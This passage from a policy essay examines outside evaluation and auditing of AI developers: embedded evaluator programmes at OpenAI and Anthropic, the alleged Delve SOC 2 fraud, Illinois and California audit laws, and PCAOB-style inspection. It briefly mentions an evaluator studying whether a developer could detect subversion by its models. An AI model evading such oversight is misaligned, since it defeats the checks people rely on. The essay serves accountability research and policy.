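OpenAI told NPR that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on frontier assurance, said the company was giving assessors "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI is right about the lack of standards, and Anthropic had said the same in September. But Anthropic agreed to much broader terms with METR a month before OpenAI's announcement, so the lack of standards doesn't explain why OpenAI's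 terms are narrower.

OpenAI's dismissal of three employees who worked on safety added to the doubts. They said afterwards that they worried the company was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that Altman's promise now looked like an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

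Boise State Public Radio reports OpenAI's defence of the programme but not its reason for the dismissals. Korbak's account carries some weight because he worked with outside evaluators while at OpenAI, though losing his job may have made him judge the company more harshly. The report doesn't show that OpenAI dismissed the three because of their views on evaluators. Whatever the reason, METR and Redwood lost a contact who had already helped one outside team through the company's records.

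### Who pays the evaluators

METR took no payment for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Transluce is taking none for its pilot. OpenAI will still cover Transluce's computing costs and provide equipment and workspace, just as it gave METR and Redwood free credits in the summer. Although this support doesn't add to anyone's salary, it gives the company some influence over how much an evaluator can do, because an evaluator who runs out of credits during a search has to ask for more or stop.

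METR can afford to refuse fees from developers because it raises money in other ways. In August it announced that it had secured about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months, for work that includes risk assessments and incident investigations. This funding lets it turn down a developer's terms and still pay its staff. But it still needs developers to give it access to unreleased models, so the funding makes it only partly independent of them.

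Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting company Accenture is much larger. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. If Anthropic spread its share evenly, it would spend $200 million a year, nearly three times the commitments METR announced. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the project. Its evaluators will test models and their safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended.

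Anthropic is paying Accenture for the evaluations but says that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). The Gujarat experiment supports that view, since auditors reported more honestly under a system that included fixed fees from a central pool. The forum's letter would allow Anthropic to pay Accenture as long as the fee did not depend on the findings, but would not allow the two companies to do other significant business with each other. Accenture helps businesses and governments use AI, so the terms should disclose whether it also earns money from work involving Anthropic's models.

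Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a stricter general standard, under which evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could easily meet the requirement of financial independence because it is large and has many other clients. Faculty's evaluation team might find that harder, because Anthropic is helping to pay for the team's growth.

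A shared fund could pay evaluators so that the company under evaluation doesn't pay them directly. Each developer might contribute based on how much compute it uses, and an outside board could hire the evaluators. The developers would still have to agree on the board's members and would still decide what access to give. Most of the restrictions in OpenAI's existing terms would therefore remain even if someone else paid the evaluators.

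### The first results

Neither programme had produced much public evidence by late November. A 23 November copy of METR's publications list contains no report from its embedded team at Anthropic. METR had reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November, but it describes both reviews as external.

Transluce's six-week assessment of OpenAI begins in early December, so it should end in mid-January 2027. OpenAI then has the right to see the report and request redactions before publication. Apollo, which is also assessing OpenAI, plans two reports, one on what training rewarded and another on testing, internal use and whether OpenAI could detect subversion.

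Transluce has promised to publish every request it makes for further access, whether OpenAI approved it, and how any refusal affected the conclusions. It will use AEF-1 to document the rest of its working conditions.

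## Compliance reports and the laws that govern their auditors

A bank or hospital that buys AI software usually asks the seller for a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report, in which a licensed accountant gives an opinion on the seller's security. Most customers of an AI company will never see a report by an evaluator who worked inside it. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, a start-up that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports, of supplying hundreds of clients with reports that no real audit supported, which Delve denies. Later that year Illinois and California passed laws on AI audits, and both allow the audited company to pay its auditor.

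### What Delve allegedly sold

In a SOC 2 report, the company's managers describe their systems, list their security controls and sign an assertion that all this is accurate. The auditor then tests the controls and gives an opinion. A Type I report covers only the design of the controls on one date, while a Type II report covers whether they worked over a period of months. American accounting standards require the auditor to design the tests and reach the conclusions independently.

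Delve, founded in 2023, sold software for preparing these audits and promised to finish in days instead of months. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* reports that the company had raised $32 million at a valuation of $300 million. In December 2025, someone emailed several hundred clients, telling them that a Delve spreadsheet with links to their draft reports had been public and that the reports were fraudulent.

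The detailed accusation came from DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, the pseudonym of an employee at one of those clients, who worked with people at several others. According to DeepDelver:

- Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions itself, sometimes before the client had described its own systems, and audit firms signed them.
- The software offered clients ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place.
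- Delve marked security training and background checks as complete for employees who hadn't done them.
- Clients could publish a web page listing their security measures before doing any work. One such page claimed a penetration test, in which hired experts try to break into a company's systems, that never happened.

The leaked files included 494 SOC 2 reports, and 493 of them contained the same sentence about security software on staff computers. All 259 Type II reports stated that the client had had no security incidents, no significant changes in key staff or their roles, and no departing customers. The sentence about incidents was missing the same word in all 259.

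The statement about staff is the hardest to believe. If each company had a 10 percent chance of such a change in three months, the chance that none of the 259 had one would be 0.9²⁵⁹, or about one in 700 billion. The statement about incidents is weaker evidence. If each company had only a 1 percent chance of an incident worth reporting in that time, the chance that none of the 259 had one would be about 7 percent.

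Delve has attributed the similarities to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Templates could explain why hundreds of companies described their security in the same words, and honest auditors also use standard wording for their opinions, but that doesn't explain why every client got the same test results. The explanation also fits badly with Delve's claim, in an earlier article quoted by DeepDelver, that "no two audit reports are the same."

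Delve's better defence is that the leaked files were drafts, so an auditor could have replaced the prepared text after doing the tests. DeepDelver alleges that the auditors signed the text unchanged. Comparing the drafts with the signed reports would show whether the text changed, and the auditors' working papers (their notes and copies of evidence) would show whether they had tested anything.

The accuser also has an interest. DeepDelver admits that its employer adopted policies it knew were inaccurate and won business with false security claims, which gives the employer a reason to blame Delve. But the admission is embarrassing, which makes the account more believable. The leaked reports come from DeepDelver, which would be a weak chain of custody if nobody else could check them. But Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, confirmed to clients that a document linking to draft reports had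 been public, and any client can compare the leaked copy of its report with its own.

Kaushik told clients that the claims were "falsified" and that their reports were still valid. He also called the source a hacker, according to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*. Y Combinator, which had invested in Delve, cut ties with it. WeMoral also mentions a class action, but that mention is weak evidence of a lawsuit.

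DeepDelver names several AI companies as Delve clients, including Bland, Cluely and Lovable. Inc. reported that Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x were moving to Delve's rivals. Infinity Compliance reports that Lovable said it was not a Delve customer. Both reports could be right if Lovable had already left.

### How to check a compliance report

A buyer who receives a report can start with the auditor's name and work back towards the evidence.

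| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the named auditor whether it issued the report | A forged or altered report | An auditor who signed without testing anything |
| Look up the auditor's licence | An invented or unlicensed firm | A licensed firm that signs other people's work |
| Compare the wording with other clients' reports | Copied test results | False results written separately for each client |
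| Trace a sample of statements to source records | Invented meetings, tests and training | Events the report left out |
| Repeat a test | A control that doesn't work today | A control that failed earlier and has since been fixed |

A buyer confirming a report should get the auditor's contact details from a licensing register, since a forger can put any telephone number on it. The buyer should also send the auditor a copy of the report or its hash, because a genuine report with one altered page would otherwise pass. If DeepDelver is right, Delve's reports would have passed this check, because the firms named in them had agreed to sign.

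A licence check might not have helped much either. DeepDelver alleges that more than 99 percent of Delve's clients over six months used one of two firms, Accorp and Gradient, and that auditors advertised as American were Indian firms with US shell companies. A licence belongs to a person or a legal entity and doesn't show who did the work. A buyer should therefore ask who tested the controls and how many hours the testing took.

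A very low price can also be a sign that an audit won't be done properly. DeepDelver says Delve cut its SOC 2 offer from $15,000 to $6,000 and added a second certification and a 200-hour penetration test. If the entire fee had gone to the people doing that test, they would have earned $30 an hour, with nothing left for either audit. DeepDelver's company got an automated scan instead of the penetration test. The cheapest pollution audits in Gujarat were also priced too low to cover the work.

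Few buyers can compare many reports from one source, because companies normally keep them confidential. But a bank with 50 software suppliers could compare the reports it already has. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* advises readers to be suspicious when dozens or hundreds of organisations all report no incidents. Comparing reports will probably become less useful, because a language model can easily describe the same invented test in 494 different ways.

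Tracing statements to their sources exposed the problem at DeepDelver's own company. Some prospective customers accepted the SOC 2 report without reading it. Others asked for supporting documents, such as the penetration test report and the latest risk assessment, and the company lost several deals because it couldn't answer their questions quickly enough.

The records an auditor starts with determine which errors the audit can find. Suppose a report says that the company closes departing employees' accounts within a day. An auditor could pick five closures from the access log and confirm that those five people had left, which would show that the log entries are real but wouldn't reveal an account that should have been closed and wasn't. To find one, the auditor has to start with payroll's list of leavers and look for each one in the log. If 40 people left and the log shows 37 closures, three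 of them may still be able to log in. Likewise, an auditor looking for hidden AI training should start with the electricity records and look for jobs that match them.

Repeating a test gives the most direct evidence. The tester might try to log in with a former employee's account, or restore a backup and see whether the files open. Both tests require the company's permission, so an auditor or inspector can run them more easily than a customer.

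### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish audit results, but enforcement has been weak. The law covers software that scores or screens job applicants and substantially assists or replaces a human decision. Since enforcement began in July 2023, an employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

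The audit measures how often the tool selects people from different groups. Suppose it selects 200 of 1,000 men, or 20 percent, and 120 of 800 women, or 15 percent. The auditor divides the women's rate by the highest rate of any group, here the men's, to get an impact ratio of 0.75. The auditor does the same for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of those with sex. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

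The auditor must not have helped to build or use the tool, and must have no financial interest in the employer or the tool's seller. But the employer or the seller can choose and pay the auditor. Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. A company that has published no audit may be breaking the law, or its software may play too small a part in its decisions to be covered. Applicants can complain to the city, but few will know that software rejected them.

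In 2025, auditors from the New York State Comptroller's office examined the city's enforcement. They rechecked employers that city officials had already reviewed and found many more apparent violations than the officials had. The violations were only apparent because proving one requires knowing how the employer uses its software. Checking a published impact ratio would be even harder because it would require recalculating the ratio from the applicants' data.

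### Illinois and California

Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of AI models in July 2026, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires annual audits from January 2028. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a "frontier model", one that takes more than 10²⁶ operations to train.

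California's governor signed two bills about AI auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 lets a state agency designate qualified auditors as "independent verification organizations" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, as CIO Dive reported. The table compares the detailed rules in the Illinois law and SB 813.

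| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|
| Does anyone have to have an audit? | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | No |
| Who picks and pays the auditor? | The developer | No rule on who picks; the audited party may pay, at market rates |
| What does independence mean? | Neither has a financial interest in the other; payment can't depend on the result | The auditor doesn't depend on the audited party for operations or management; payment can't depend on the result |
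| Which records must be kept? | The developer keeps the full report while a frontier model is deployed and for five more years | The auditor keeps anything it redacts from its yearly report to the state for five years |
| Who may inspect the auditor? | The law assigns nobody | A state agency reviews applications and can withdraw the designation, but has no express power to inspect audits |
| What does a false report cost? | Up to $1 million for a developer's own false statements, then up to $3 million each; no penalty for the auditor | The auditor can lose its designation |

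The Illinois audit has some good features. Its report must name the people who did the work, disclose their conflicts of interest, and explain their methods and the kinds of information they saw. The lead auditor must sign it. The developer must then publish a redacted copy within 30 days, so the developer can't delay an unfavorable report indefinitely, as OpenAI perhaps could under its agreements with outside assessors.

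But the developer also writes most of the rules that the auditor checks. The law requires the developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it handles catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, from cybersecurity to internal use of models, but the law seldom specifies how strict it must be. A developer that promises to review its safeguards once a year can pass more easily than one that promises monthly reviews. SOC 2 has the same weakness, because each company supplies its own list of controls.

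Whether the law applies also depends on a compute claim. The 10²⁶ operations include those used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning or other material changes. If a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 2 × 10²⁵ to fine-tune it, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law applies. The law doesn't explicitly require the auditor to check this total, or to look for models that the developer has wrongly placed below the threshold. A careful auditor could still ask about both, since it has a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit.

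The Illinois law may also make it hard to check an auditor's work afterwards. To protect its secrets, a developer may restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read everything on its premises. These restrictions are understandable for model weights, which would be valuable to a thief. But the law requires the developer to keep only the report, and it doesn't require anyone to keep the auditor's working papers or the logs behind the findings. Someone who doubted the report five years later could find its full text but little of the evidence for it.

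The auditor could avoid part of this problem by listing every file it relied on, with a hash of each. The developer would keep the files, and an inspector could later use the hashes to confirm that they had not changed. The list would reveal almost nothing secret, so the developer would have little reason to refuse.

State officials may not see the full report either. The developer sends a redacted version to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It decides on the redactions itself, and they can cover trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to an unredacted copy. The law exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public records requests, so its drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some of them. The attorney general might need a subpoena or a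 lawsuit to get one.

The law gives employees some protection if they report a danger or a violation to someone on a list that includes the attorney general, federal authorities and certain colleagues. The outside auditor isn't on the list. An engineer who knows that a monitoring system was off for two weeks is protected for telling the state, but this law doesn't clearly protect telling the auditor, whose job is to find such problems. Adding the auditor to the list would be a simple improvement.

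The term "financial interest" could also cause disputes because the law doesn't define it. Owning shares would surely count, but it is less clear whether a large consulting contract or an arrangement like the one between Anthropic and Accenture would. The law also sets no limit on how long an auditor may keep the same client.

The fines are small relative to the revenue of the developers the law covers. Even for the smallest, with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of that. Only the attorney general can sue under the law, and a developer has a defence if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith. An auditor who signed a false report could still face a claim for fraud or breach of contract under other laws.

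California's SB 813 focuses more on the auditor. By January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating auditors and procedures for suspending or ending a designation. The grounds it must consider include false statements in audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor documentation and weak cybersecurity. Designated auditors must report every year on changes to their funding and methods.

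The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the law, which McNerney wrote, a first-in-the-nation framework for independent assessments. These assessments are voluntary, but the law gives developers one reason to want them. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, a court can treat an audit done to a recognised standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence. That makes the quality of the auditor more important, since a lenient report could help a careless developer in court.

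An earlier version of the bill, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), would have created a special commission on AI standards and safety. The final law gives the work to an existing agency with many other duties. That agency could still do the job well, but a legal duty to check something doesn't provide the staff to do it, as the Commerce Department's backlog of chip inspections shows.

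### The EU code and the White House accord

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary but backed by a law. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to test their most capable models themselves and to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test them too. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as a similar one already assessed, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The second exception allows for a real shortage of evaluators, but a developer could also fail to find one because it offered unattractive terms.

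In the EU, as in Illinois, the developer chooses the evaluator. But under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can also demand documents from the developer, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to test it. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying misleading information. These powers apply to developers, so nobody routinely inspects the evaluator's own work.

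The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary and has no comparable law behind it. It asks AI developers to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work. An independent committee of each company's board is supposed to oversee the findings and the response.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord leaves out the most important details: who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could have its safety controls assessed by the firm that designed them, or agree on a scope that excludes the worst risks. Desai is right about the gap, though she runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain customers from stricter rules on who may do this work.

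Illinois lets a developer comply with equivalent federal rules instead of the state's own, but only if the federal rules require independent audits that are at least as strict. The accord probably wouldn't qualify, because it is voluntary and doesn't define an independent auditor.

### Arthur Andersen and the board that inspects auditors

Accountants faced similar questions after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Andersen had approved accounts that hid large debts and losses, and its staff shredded documents about Enron as an investigation approached. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005 because the jury instructions were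 faulty, but by then Andersen had lost nearly all its clients and staff.

Until then, American accounting firms had mostly reviewed one another's work. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit companies listed on the stock market. The new system works roughly as follows:

1. An accounting firm has to register with the board before it can audit a listed company. A committee of the company's independent directors hires the firm, and the company pays.
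2. The firm can't sell that client certain other services, such as bookkeeping or designing its financial systems. The partner in charge of the audit has to change every five years.
3. The firm keeps its working papers for seven years.
4. The board's inspectors choose some of the audits and check whether the papers support the firm's opinions. They visit the largest firms every year and the others at least once every three years.
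5. The board can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, oversees the board.

The client still pays the auditor, as in Gujarat's old system, but the inspections add something like a backcheck. An auditor who wants to please the client has to consider that an inspector may read the file. Listed companies and brokers fund most of the inspections through fees, so the inspectors don't depend on the goodwill of any one firm they inspect.

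Inspectors can be compromised too. Former PCAOB staff at KPMG, another large accounting firm, obtained confidential lists of the KPMG audits that the board planned to inspect. KPMG staff then improved the files for some of those audits. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined KPMG $50 million in 2019. Surprise inspections only work if the list of audits to be inspected stays secret, and people who move between inspectors and auditors can take that information with them. Such moves are likely to be common in AI because so few people have the necessary skills.

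RISCPoint's *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026), a press release, warns that the market for SOC 2 reports is repeating the mistakes that destroyed Andersen. RISCPoint sells compliance services and would gain if buyers lost confidence in cheaper competitors. But the comparison points to a real gap, because the PCAOB doesn't inspect SOC 2 work. State boards license the accountants who do it, and another accounting firm reviews their practice every three years. The firm under review usually chooses its reviewer, so this part of the profession still works much as it did before 2002.

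Members of Congress from both parties have drafted the Great American AI Act, which would bring AI auditing closer to the PCAOB model. According to DLA Piper, the discussion draft would require the federal government to license and oversee the organisations that audit large AI developers. Virginia has also told its officials to study whether such a system is feasible.

An inspector of AI auditors could review every audit each year, which the PCAOB cannot do. American accountants audit thousands of listed companies, so the board can examine only a sample of their work, whereas very few companies would need an audit under the Illinois law. The inspector could also repeat some of the auditor's tests on the model itself, which would expose an invented result much better than reading the audit file would.

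The difficulty is access to the evidence. A PCAOB inspector can ask an accounting firm for its working papers. Under the Illinois law, an AI auditor might have no copies to hand over, so an inspector would have to go to the developer, which could have changed or deleted the records since the audit. A law that created an inspector would also need to make developers preserve the evidence and give the inspector access to it. Funding should be easier, because Illinois already charges each large developer a share of the cost of running the law and could use the same charge to pay for inspections.

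### Who should do the audits?

Governments could employ auditors directly. A public auditor doesn't need the developer's business, can have legal power to demand records, and can see national security information that a private firm can't. But a government that hopes its own companies will beat a rival country's has an interest in the result, as CAISI's comparisons of American and Chinese models illustrated. Public agencies also struggle to match AI companies' salaries.

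Private auditors can hire faster and pay more, and several of them can check the same developer, but there are too few of them now. According to Tech Jack Solutions, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argues that the auditors Illinois will require don't exist yet, nor do agreed methods or standards of evidence. The group's members include Google and Meta, which would have to pay for the audits, so it has a reason to stress the difficulty. It is partly right, though, since even the evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI had no common method by late 2026. A requirement that starts in 2028 gives people a reason to train as auditors and agree on methods before then.

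The third option is to build on existing assurance standards such as SOC 2. Desai argues that accountants have spent decades working out rules on competence, independence and quality control, and that AI needs these as well as technical skill, because an expert on model behaviour may know little about testing a company's internal controls and an accountant may not recognise a dangerous capability. She points to a new service that combines a SOC 2 examination with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. It comes from the American Institute of CPAs, the accountants' professional body, and AIUC, which runs a certification scheme for AI agents.

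Quarterly retesting suits software that changes often, and a company that already has a yearly SOC 2 audit could add AI tests fairly cheaply. But each of the allegedly false Delve reports stated that the auditor had examined the evidence as the same professional standards require. If DeepDelver is right, hundreds of companies had reports that appeared to meet those standards, and a badly protected spreadsheet exposed the problem before any professional review did.

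The most practical arrangement is probably for private auditors to work to detailed standards and for a public body to inspect them. That body should choose the auditor where it can. Where only two or three firms are qualified, it could at least approve the developer's choice and make the auditor hard to dismiss. It would also need the unredacted report, the evidence behind it and enough technical staff to repeat some of the tests without telling the auditor which ones.
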